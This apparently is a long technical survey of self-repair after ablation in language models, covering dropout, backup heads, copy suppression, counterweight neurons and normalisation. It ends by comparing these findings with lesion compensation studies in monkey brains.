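An early informal test on GPT-Neo, another EleutherAI model trained without dropout, gave the tester the impression that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent". The tester, who described the test on a research forum, fed the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, so that it could predict the second half by copying the first. Four heads in layer 6 attended to the token that needed copying. Removing head 6.1 made the predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. But after 6.1 had been removed,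 removing the other three made the predictions worse.

All four heads are in the same layer, so removing one could not change the output of the other three. Later layers must have used that output differently, as the tester also suspected. The test did not include a matching model trained with dropout, so "to a lesser extent" is an impression rather than a measurement.

Testing whether dropout is *sufficient* is harder because transformers trained without it already compensate, so researchers have no compensation-free transformer to add it to. GPT-2 gives some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that dropout gives every head a backup. Its dropout rate was the same for every head, yet Rushing and Nanda suspected that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token get little repair in the models they studied.

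### Where GPT-2's dropout falls

The argument that dropout rewards backups holds only if training sometimes removes the component being backed up. Whether GPT-2's attention heads were ever removed this way depends on which numbers the dropout masks covered.

The masks that matter here cover the attention weights and the output of the layers, both at the rate of 0.1 given on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* gives the order of operations inside an attention layer. The program joins the outputs of the twelve heads, multiplies the result by a matrix, and only then applies the mask for the layer's output. The multiplication adds the heads together, so each of the 768 values that the mask can zero is already a sum over all twelve heads. The mask can't remove one head and leave the other eleven. (Hugging Face wrote this code for its own library,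 so it is indirect evidence of what OpenAI did in training.)

This mask disturbs a single head only slightly. The head's direct effect on a logit is a sum of 768 products, one for each value in its output. If all the products are equal, the mask makes the direct effect vary from step to step with a standard deviation of √(q/768) times the effect's size, where q = p/(1 − p) as before. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this is 1.2%. If dropout instead removed the whole head at the same rate, the standard deviation would be √q, or 33%. In a real head, some products are larger than others and some have opposite signs, so the true figure is higher than 1.2%, but the mask almost never removes the head's information entirely.

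The mask on the attention weights, by contrast, acts inside each head, before the heads are added together, and is drawn separately for every head and every pair of positions. Suppose a name mover places nearly all its attention on "Mary". In one training step out of ten, the mask zeroes that weight and the head passes on almost nothing about the name, which is very close to ablating the head. If the head instead spreads its attention evenly over four tokens that carry the same information, losing one of them matters less.

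| Mask at a rate of 0.1 | What it can zero | Variation in one head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Layer output | One of 768 values, for all twelve heads at once | 1.2% if all values matter equally |
| Attention weights, head reads one token | Everything the head reads | 33% |
| Attention weights, head reads four tokens equally | A quarter of what the head reads | 17% |
| Whole heads (not used in GPT-2) | The head's entire output | 33% |

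Dropout on layer outputs therefore does little to encourage a backup for any particular head. Dropout on attention weights does encourage backups, but mainly for heads that read from one token at a time. Name movers are such heads, so the guess by Wang and colleagues is more plausible for their circuit than for attention heads in general.

Even there, training only loosely matches the experiment. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, but the attention mask cuts all three off from "Mary" in only about one training step in a thousand (0.1³). A backup that worked only when all three were cut off would hardly ever have been useful in training. One that became active whenever even a single name mover was cut off would have been useful far more often, because this happens to at least one of the three in 27% of steps. Such a backup might also help when all three are missing.

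The layer-output mask also applies to the MLP layers, but only after their neurons' outputs have been combined. Unlike the original form of dropout, GPT-2's dropout therefore never switched off single neurons. Results from small networks whose dropout removes whole neurons don't carry over directly to neurons in GPT-2 either.

### Comparisons of matched models

Three studies have compared networks that differ mainly in their use of dropout. None removed a component and measured how later components responded, so each is evidence about self-repair only under a further assumption.

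*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except for dropout on the residual stream. The paper studies entropy neurons, which make a model less confident without much changing which token it favours. An entropy neuron adds a vector to the residual stream in a direction that the final matrix W maps to nearly zero, so the vector has little direct effect on any logit. But it increases the stream's norm, which raises the scale factor S and so shrinks all the logits.

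Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular values of W to find out how many such directions there are. Singular values measure how much W stretches or shrinks vectors in each of a set of perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 values are close to zero. In the Pythia comparison, the model trained with dropout generally had lower singular values than the one trained without it, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest values.

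Their explanation is that dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly. This redundancy can create directions in the stream that have no effect on the logits. For example, if two values carry the same signal and W adds them, a vector that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the logits unchanged.

This is evidence that dropout increased one kind of redundancy in a language model, but it doesn't show that the model has more backups. This redundancy could even make self-repair look larger without adding any backups. Removing an entropy neuron lowers S, and the usual formula would often count the resulting growth of the logits as self-repair. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they compared only the matrices of the two Pythia versions, not their neurons.

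Their results for other models suggest that dropout isn't the only influence. Changes in S accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, although Meta reports no dropout for the Llama family. In the Pythia and Gemma models, the share was only 30% to 40%.

Liu and colleagues asked whether dropout changes how language models store facts. They trained BERT models at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters at rates of 0 and 0.3. They tested factual editing only on BERT. Each edit replaced the object of a stored fact with another of the same kind, as one might replace a country's capital with a different city. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new answer to phrasings that hadn't been used to make the edit.

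The facts were edited with two methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small helper network to turn an ordinary training update into a change of weights that affects only the chosen fact. It succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout, once that model had trained for long enough. The difference was statistically clear but tiny, and MEND's success rate was above 99% in both models. ReFT adjusts the vectors inside the model as it runs, without changing the weights. It worked equally well with and without dropout.

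Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to change, but they didn't look for the copies. If there were many and they restored the old answer after an edit, one would expect edits to fail more than occasionally. The ReFT result is more relevant to ablation, because ReFT also changes activations while the weights stay fixed and later components can react. It shows no sign that dropout made the model more resistant. However, ReFT is trained until it produces the new answer, so it may learn to override any backups, whereas an ablation only removes something, and the rest of the network then responds.

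The remaining comparison concerns image classifiers. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how many neurons one can discard from a network's second-to-last layer before it becomes much less useful. (This is Vedant Nanda, not the Neel Nanda who worked with Rushing.) They picked neurons at random, trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the full layer. If n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number that keeps a chosen share of the full accuracy, their measure of redundancy is

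DR = 1 − f/n

A standard ResNet50, an image network, has 2,048 neurons in this layer. If the classifier had to keep 90% of its accuracy, 90% of the neurons were dispensable for sorting small pictures into ten kinds of object, but only 20% for sorting flowers into 102 kinds.

Nanda and colleagues expected dropout to increase this redundancy. They trained versions of the network with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 on the same layer and found almost no effect. The layer's width mattered much more. In a version with only eight neurons, nearly all of them were needed. They conclude that redundancy may be unavoidable in any layer that is wide enough.

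This seems to conflict with the AlexNet experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which dropout on the fifth layer greatly reduced the damage from removing single units. But Zhou and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged, while Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset of neurons. A new classifier can use information that the original network never relied on. Both results could hold if wide layers contain a lot of duplicate information with or without dropout, and dropout changes how evenly the following layers use it. The effect of ablation depends on what those layers use. The two experiments also differ in network, layer and task, any of which might explain the disagreement instead.

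Together, the three comparisons modestly support the claim that dropout changes how networks store or use information, but they provide almost no information about whether dropout increases self-repair in language models.

### Natural dropout

If models trained without dropout also compensate, something else in their training must make compensation useful or produce it as a side effect. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled by the compensation because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use, so the ability to withstand ablation seems to waste parameters.

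McGrath and colleagues suggest that the compensation might be useful during training. A step of gradient descent that improves the model on one batch of text may damage a component that other texts depend on. If this happens often enough, it acts as "natural dropout", and a model that can tolerate a failed layer will learn better than one that can't. They stress that this is a conjecture and offer no evidence for it. They also mention superposition, the overlapping storage of features, as an alternative explanation that others have suggested.

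A difference between natural and ordinary dropout weakens the conjecture. Ordinary dropout repeatedly removes a unit for one step and then returns it intact, so a permanent backup remains useful. In natural dropout, a component that gradient descent has damaged stays damaged until further training repairs it, and the rest of the network can adapt meanwhile. Training might repair the component or move its function elsewhere without keeping a backup.

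The conjecture makes testable predictions. Some components should suddenly get worse between consecutive checkpoints, while others make up for them. Larger training steps should cause more of this damage and so more self-repair, at least while training remains stable. Rohweder and colleagues showed that compensation in OLMo-1B changes over the course of training, but their measurements don't show whether damage to components came first.

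### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda prefer a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token, and each layer acts to reduce the error in that guess. Removing a component leaves a larger error, which later layers correct as they would any other. A model could therefore compensate for ablation even if no components were dropped during its training.

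A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose each later layer closes a fraction k of the gap between the current logit and the value it is heading for. If a researcher removes a component with L layers still to come, those layers restore the fraction

1 − (1 − k)ᴸ

of the loss. With k at 0.1, ten later layers restore 65%, five restore 41% and one restores 10%. This fits the finding that the last layers of a network get little compensation from later layers. But it doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. All heads in a layer have the same number of layers after them, so they should all be repaired equally, and repair should never exceed 100%. Neither is true.

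Rushing and Nanda suggest a less uniform process. An early component might write a signal into the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head that can do the task reads the signal, does the task and writes that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the original signal stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability does the task. Under this process, only some heads could have later heads able to replace them.

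As evidence, Rushing and Nanda point out that models tend to build up the right answer gradually over many layers, and can still be fairly accurate without the last one. They also added a single head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less than before. In GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect of head 21.1 fell in proportion to how much of its own output they had added, as one would expect if the head's output also marks the task as done. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both effects.

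Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text even when no head has been removed, so they aren't only backups. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the earlier name movers had read, the backups also began to copy names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal. But replacing the stream also removes everything the layers in between had added, so the result doesn't show that the name movers' output is what normally stops the backups from copying names.

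The hypothesis doesn't explain every head. Induction heads seem to lack backups, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is because the model relies on induction heads for nearly every text. Some circuits also depend on steps in a fixed order. For example, S-inhibition heads must act before the name movers they steer. A later layer can't easily redo a step whose result an earlier layer needed.

This evidence is also hard to use against dropout because the heads that Rushing and Nanda describe in most detail are in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which were trained with dropout. Marshall and Kirchner's argument about error correction implies that training with noise would itself reward layers that correct errors in the residual stream. Iterative inference may therefore describe *how* a model compensates, while dropout is one reason it learned to. The two explanations conflict only if models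 trained without dropout correct their predictions just as strongly.

### An experiment that would decide

To test whether dropout increases self-repair, researchers would need to train several copies of the same language model on the same text, with the dropout rate (such as 0, 0.1 or 0.3) as the only planned difference. They would also train each version from several random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the text, because two models with the same dropout rate can differ by chance.

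Experiments should also vary where dropout is applied. If self-repair rises with dropout on attention weights but not with dropout on layer outputs, GPT-2's training could have produced its backup heads for the reason the calculation above suggests. If self-repair rises only when dropout removes whole heads, dropout can cause backup heads but probably didn't cause the ones in GPT-2. If it doesn't rise at all, the original guess is wrong.

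After training, the researchers would turn dropout off and measure the self-repair of heads with the same ablation method in every model. They would have to remove the same amount of direct effect each time, as Gupta and colleagues did when comparing models of different sizes. They should also repeat the measurement with the scale factor S held fixed. Otherwise they could mistake a difference in normalisation, which Stolfo and colleagues' results might lead them to expect, for a difference in backups. They could then use the method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which looks for heads whose contribution grows once others are ablated, to identify the heads responsible for any remaining difference.

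Liu and colleagues found that their Pythia models learned more slowly with dropout, and that higher dropout rates slowed them more. Self-repair changes during training, so a model trained with dropout might differ from the others only because it is at an earlier stage of learning. Comparing models both after the same number of steps and at the same quality of prediction would help to separate the effect of dropout itself from that of slower learning.

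Much of the material already exists. EleutherAI's public models *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout* were, going by their names, trained with dropout throughout and on attention only, respectively. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides nine additional training runs at each of five sizes, including 160 million parameters, which can be used to measure the spread between seeds. Liu and colleagues also trained their 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia at dropout rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.3, with three seeds, but used these runs only to compare how well the models learned.

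A researcher could therefore start without training any models, by measuring self-repair in the ten standard 160-million-parameter models and in one of the dropout versions. The result would be suggestive at best, because even if dropout made no difference, the dropout model would have the highest self-repair of the eleven about one time in eleven. With three dropout models trained from different seeds, the chance that all three would rank above all ten standard models by luck would be 1 in 286.

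## Whether components respond to damage or already opposed each other

The best-understood mechanisms of self-repair do not require any component to detect that another is missing. Some of the repair is an arithmetic effect of the final normalisation step. Some comes from components that already counteracted the removed one in the intact network and have less to counteract without it. Backup heads are harder to classify because the usual experiment compares the network only with and without the component.

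### Repair by normalisation

Consider a head in the last attention layer, with nothing after it except the division by the scale factor S. Removing the head changes S to a new value S′. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the right token's logit:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect at the original S. The term with the logit in it rescales what the model already had, and the other term is the loss of the head's contribution, also rescaled. If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then

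Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in S offsets 38% of the head's direct effect. With the same logit and ratio, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.2 would leave the logit almost unchanged, and removing a weaker one would raise it.

S usually falls because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and replacing it with output from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen the stream again. Rushing and Nanda checked this in Pythia-160M, where the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so only normalisation follows the heads in the last layer. Zeroing one of these heads sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

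For heads in earlier layers, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining self-repair to normalisation. This gave them a rough estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect.

A smaller S also magnifies the logits of wrong tokens. If the runner-up has a logit of 8, rescaling adds 0.16 to it and 0.20 to the right token, so the right token's lead grows by only 0.04. Normalisation therefore affects the difference between two logits much less than it affects either logit alone. A researcher can also exclude this effect by holding S at its value in the intact model during the ablation.

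### Copy suppression

Attention heads can produce self-repair by doing less of something they normally do. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains what head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small does across ordinary web text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". By correcting the model's tendency to copy too readily, the head improves its predictions overall.

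Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream predicted one particular token. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, it would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of that token. They also calculated how attending to a single token would change the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. When they ran the model with the head limited to these two behaviors, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

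On the indirect object task, the name movers promote "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, there is a weaker prediction to suppress. To find out how much of the self-repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. A component's share of the self-repair is

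(y − x) / Σ(y − x)

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, together account for 39%.

Backup heads account for some of the rest. When a name mover copies a name, head 10.7 attends to that name more and lowers its logit more, while a backup head attends to the name less and so copies it less. Removing the name mover reverses both changes, and each reversal raises the correct name's logit. The name movers' output thus already suppresses the backup heads in the intact network, and a backup head needs no separate signal that something has failed.

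This account is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues expected the later heads to respond to the part of the residual stream that directly predicts the name, but it had little effect on self-repair. They also found heads that suppress copying in Pythia and Llama 2 models, including models trained without dropout, but these heads were weaker in larger models, and the mechanism behind the indirect object task didn't carry over to those models.

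### Neurons that cancel earlier output

McGrath and colleagues found reduced erasure in whole MLP layers, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. It likewise occurs only if the early component causes the later one's opposition. If something further upstream drove both of them, removing the early component would leave the opposition in place, and the logit would fall by the early component's full direct effect.

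To find the individual neurons responsible for self-repair, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11, just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and picked out the neuron in that layer whose contribution rose most on each token. In most cases that neuron had lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only its total effect would have hidden the neuron's opposing contribution.

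A few neurons did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons that did the repair varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

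Picking the neuron that rose most also favours neurons that started low, so some neurons would look like erasure neurons even if their changes were random. It would be fairer to choose the components before ablation and to test more than one ablation strength, because a component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to the ablation can look identical in a single before-and-after comparison.

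### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu ran such a test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They used the four models in which changing one or two neurons, which they call the core, had cut the preference for the correct true-or-false verdict by more than half. They moved the core's signal along the dose scale from +1 (normal activity) through 0 (the midpoint) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), rather than only deleting it.

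The researchers chose the later components from the weights alone, before running any doses. They looked for neurons, and directions in the output of attention heads, that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" in any language. Of these, 81 came after a core neuron. To measure a component's contribution E at a given dose, they replaced its activity with the value it takes on the partner statement under the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. E is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

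They propose that between −1 and +1 the contribution follows a straight line,

E = own + γλ

where λ is the dose. The constant, own, is what the component contributes when the core no longer distinguishes true from false. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the component. If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

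In layer 31 of the Mistral model, a neuron that promotes the word "false" has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The table compares its fitted line with an imaginary switch that matches the line at both ends and flips at the midpoint.

| Dose | Fitted line | Imaginary switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| +0.5 | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| 0 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

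Measuring only the two ends of the dose range could not distinguish a response to damage from existing opposition. At the half doses, the two predictions differ by 0.20, a quarter of the neuron's range, and the measured values differed from the line predicted by existing opposition by at most about 2% of that range. A component that switched on only when the core's signal was lost would contribute the same amount until that point, but this neuron's opposition weakened as soon as the signal did.

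A linear relationship also explains how a component that opposed the correct answer can come to support it without any change in how it responds to the core. A counterweight subtracts a fraction of the core's signal, so when that signal favours the wrong answer, the counterweight favours the right one. In the Gemma model at a dose of −1, a single counterweight that had opposed the correct verdict in the intact model supplied 31% of the lead that the correct verdict still had on true statements.

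### How strong the evidence for the line is

Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The test concerned only the slope, so it doesn't show that the 68 responses were linear.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether each component's response was straight by fitting a line to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then comparing it with the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But both a simple curve and straight segments joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the half-dose results better. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly straight, with some real curvature.

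This is good evidence against a switch that flips at the same dose on every statement. It is weaker evidence against switches that flip at different doses on different statements, because each point averages several hundred pairs, and averaging many steps at different doses can produce a gentle slope.

The law also has a limited range. Beyond −1, most responses leveled off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines. The experiment covered one main task, and the researchers chose components whose outputs relate to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among components in general could be quite different.

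The claim that the opposition already existed depends more on the measurement at +1, where nothing has been changed, than on the shape of the line. The most prominent counterweights in all four models opposed the correct verdict in that state, but the core caused only part of the opposition. Among the 47 components for which the researchers could calculate the core's share, it typically accounted for 39% of the contribution in the intact network. The rest remained when the core stopped distinguishing true from false.

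A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer. One direction in a Mistral attention head added about 0.22 to the correct verdict's lead in the intact model and 0.30 at the midpoint, according to its fitted line. It counts as a counterweight because it contributes more when the core's signal is weaker, but "partial backup" would describe it just as well.

The weights give separate evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's output direction in the residual stream with the directions each later component reads. Components whose reading directions matched the core's output more closely tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This calculation predicts which components will respond most but not whether they are counterweights or relays. It also predicts a component's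 contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it isn't specific to the slope. The main counterweights appear in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning didn't create them.

### The GPT-2 circuit on the dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, using the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The core was the two name movers in layer 9 (heads 9.6 and 9.9), and the opposite answer was the other name. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond.

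Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next. The other six, five backup heads and the third name mover (10.0), had slopes between −0.13 and −0.02. Two more backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.

The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the name movers were affecting it largely through head 10.7, which was free to react. When they moved 10.7 along the scale together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. One counterweight, 10.7, had been masking how strongly another, 11.10, depended on the name movers.

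Here only the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, matched the slopes. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers influence later heads by changing what those heads attend to.

The phrase "a counterweight with less to oppose" accurately describes head 10.7 after the ablation. In the experiment, the backups' contributions rise gradually as the name movers' signal weakens, which counts against a threshold. But Wang and colleagues found that the backups slightly favoured the right name in the intact model, so they were opposing the name movers' influence on them rather than the right answer. Whether to call their extra copying released opposition or backup is then mostly a choice of words.

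Neither set of experiments rules out a true dormant backup, which would have almost no connection to the core in the intact network and would become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that finding one would refute their account in that setting.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the rise in a counterweight's contribution. That figure covers only the rescaling of one later neuron's own output. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is the share of a removed head's direct effect that comes back when a smaller S magnifies the whole logit, so the two results need not conflict.

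When S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling raises a logit of 10 by 0.20 and moves a neuron's contribution from −1.0 to −1.02, which strengthens its opposition. In half of the cases Ahmad and colleagues examined, rescaling pushed in the opposite direction to the observed change. A positive scale factor can't turn opposition into support, so rescaling can't explain the neurons that changed sign.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, while moving a core neuron to its value for the opposite answer can leave the stream's length unchanged because it replaces one signal with another. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't apply to deletions. Researchers who delete components therefore still need to control for normalisation.

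### States that no input produces

Ablation creates unnatural states, and later components may react to them in ways that have no role in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional. After finding that normalisation accounted for part of the repair, they suggested that many other cases might also be side effects of pushing the network outside its normal states. They recommend patching only selected paths through the network or avoiding zero ablation.

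Gentler replacements such as mean ablation don't fully solve the problem. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the typical dose from mean ablation was close to 0 for both name movers. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of sentence pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. An average over all the sentences would mix results from inside the range, where responses follow the line, with results from outside it, where they level off.

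Language models can report some disturbances to their activations. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave four models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families a prompt containing two sentences. While the model processed one of the sentences, they applied dropout or random noise to the output of every attention and MLP layer. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All four models were around 80% accurate or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

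The models might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers asked which of the two sentences was about a given topic, such as animals. Over a range of disturbance strengths, every model detected the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of these topic questions correctly.

Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of distinguishing dropout from noise without examples. It was strongly biased towards answering "dropout", and its accuracy on noise rose only from 4.3% to 15.5% as the noise grew stronger. When the researchers called the two options "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise correctly up to 89.6% of the time. According to the models' documentation, they were trained with neither dropout nor noise, so the ability doesn't come from experience of either.

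A model can thus answer easy questions almost perfectly while its activations carry detectable traces of interference, so unchanged accuracy after an ablation is poor evidence that the rest of the network is working normally. The result also makes a real response to damage more plausible, since later layers can have access to information that something is wrong. But disturbing every layer throughout a sentence is far more drastic than removing one head, and Fornasiere and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information to compensate.

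### What changes for the interpreter

If a later component already opposed the removed one, a small total effect can accurately measure how much the removed component matters to the output. For example, a head may add 1.0 to a logit and also cause a later component to subtract 0.7. The head's net effect is then only 0.3, and its direct effect of 1.0 overstates its influence. If the later component is instead a backup that becomes active only when the head is removed, the head supplies the full 1.0 in the intact network, and ablation understates its contribution.

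The table gives the logit in each case, with made-up numbers chosen so that removing the head has the same result in both.

| What the researcher removes | Later component is a pure counterweight | Later component is a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The head | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| The later component | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Removing only the later component raises the logit if that component is a counterweight and has no effect if it is a dormant backup. Removing both the head and the later component does more damage than removing the head alone only if the later component is a backup. Many real components will fall between these two cases, because only part of their activity depends on the head.

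Whether a component responds to damage or already opposed other components affects whether it belongs in a circuit. A component that opposes others in the intact model influences that model's answers, so an explanation of those answers has to include it. For example, GPT-2 Small's confidence in "Mary" depends on head 10.7 as well as on the name movers. A backup that is inactive in the intact model explains only what the model would do after damage.

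The distinction also matters when changing a model's behaviour. Deleting a counterweight strengthens the behaviour it opposed, whereas deleting a dormant backup has no immediate effect but makes the behaviour easier to remove later. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a similar mistake could occur in steering, where a developer adjusts activations to push a model towards some behaviour, such as telling the truth. The developer might strengthen a neuron because its activity closely tracks whether a statement is true, but if that neuron is a counterweight, this would push the model's verdict the wrong way.

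## What lesion studies in brains show about compensation

Neuroscientists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what a lesion's effects reveal about the missing part of the brain. A lesion can make a region look less important than it was if other regions take over its function, or more important if intact regions stop working properly without it.

At a medical congress in London in 1881, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could still walk and avoid obstacles despite large lesions to its cortex, the outer layer of the brain. His opponent, David Ferrier, presented a monkey with paralysis on one side after a lesion to its motor cortex, the part of the cortex where electrical stimulation can produce movement. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) recount this debate and the confusion that followed it in *A robust role for motor cortex*. Charles Sherrington and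 his colleagues later removed the motor area for an arm or leg in monkeys, and the animals regained most of their skilled movements, such as peeling a banana. Removing the neighbouring areas as well, or the matching area on the other side of the brain, caused no new impairment in the recovered limb, so the researchers never found what had taken over. Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole removed smaller pieces of monkeys' motor cortex. When they later removed the surrounding tissue, the symptoms returned, which suggests that this tissue had been compensating.

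### Compensation within a session and within a trial

More recent experiments can follow compensation as it happens. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of a monkey's brain contains neurons that become more active as evidence builds up for looking in a particular direction. Two earlier studies had silenced LIP and found little or no effect on monkeys' decisions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that unaffected parts of the brain had made up for the loss. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies had and tracked the effect throughout each session.

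Two of the four monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and the other two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right. The researchers silenced LIP on one side of the brain. Three monkeys received muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons for hours, and the fourth received a drug that acted on receptors the researchers had added to its neurons. Each side of the brain deals mainly with the opposite side of space, so silencing LIP on one side should bias a monkey against targets on the other.

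In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the affected side less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they initially got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias was also weaker at the start of sessions on later days. The researchers found no such trend in the fourth monkey, but they varied its dose between sessions. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the monkeys' choices recovered without any recovery in the silenced tissue.

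Averaging accuracy over a whole session could easily hide an effect like this. Suppose silencing a region lowers a monkey's accuracy on one side by 20 percentage points, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials. In a session of 1,500 trials, the average loss is only 3.3 points. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies also silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, which would have made the effect weaker and the compensation faster. They don't know what compensated, but it could have been spared parts of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, or frontal areas with similar neurons.

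Compensation can be much faster than this. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, studied the middle temporal area (MT), where each neuron responds most to motion in a particular direction. They gave MT neurons in two monkeys a light-sensitive protein, so that shining a red laser on a small cluster of neurons with the same preferred direction suppressed their activity. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the laser was on for a random half of the trials. The researchers expressed the laser's effect as the change in motion strength (the percentage of dots moving together) that would have shifted the monkeys' choices by the same amount.

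In the ten longest sessions, laser suppression shifted choices away from the neurons' preferred direction by the equivalent of 3.5 percentage points of motion strength during the first 500 trials. After that, the shift was 0.7 points, which could have been chance. The laser was still effective in the later trials, when it reduced the neurons' activity by 40%, compared with 28% in the early trials.

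Fetsch and colleagues then compared trials of different lengths among the first 500 of each session. The dots were visible for between 95 and 925 milliseconds, and the laser was on for almost all of that time. The shift was 4.7 points when the dots lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, but only 0.6 when they lasted longer. The laser suppressed the neurons equally during the early part of short and long trials, and the monkeys couldn't know in advance how long a trial would last. Something later in the longer trials must have undone the effect of the early suppression.

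Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later regions detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and turn to other sources, though they call this speculative. They doubt that the monkeys learned to distrust the suppressed neurons because relying on them reduced rewards, since the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the laser than without it. Interference doesn't always lead to compensation. When the group had earlier electrically stimulated neurons in one of the same monkeys, the resulting bias lasted the whole session.

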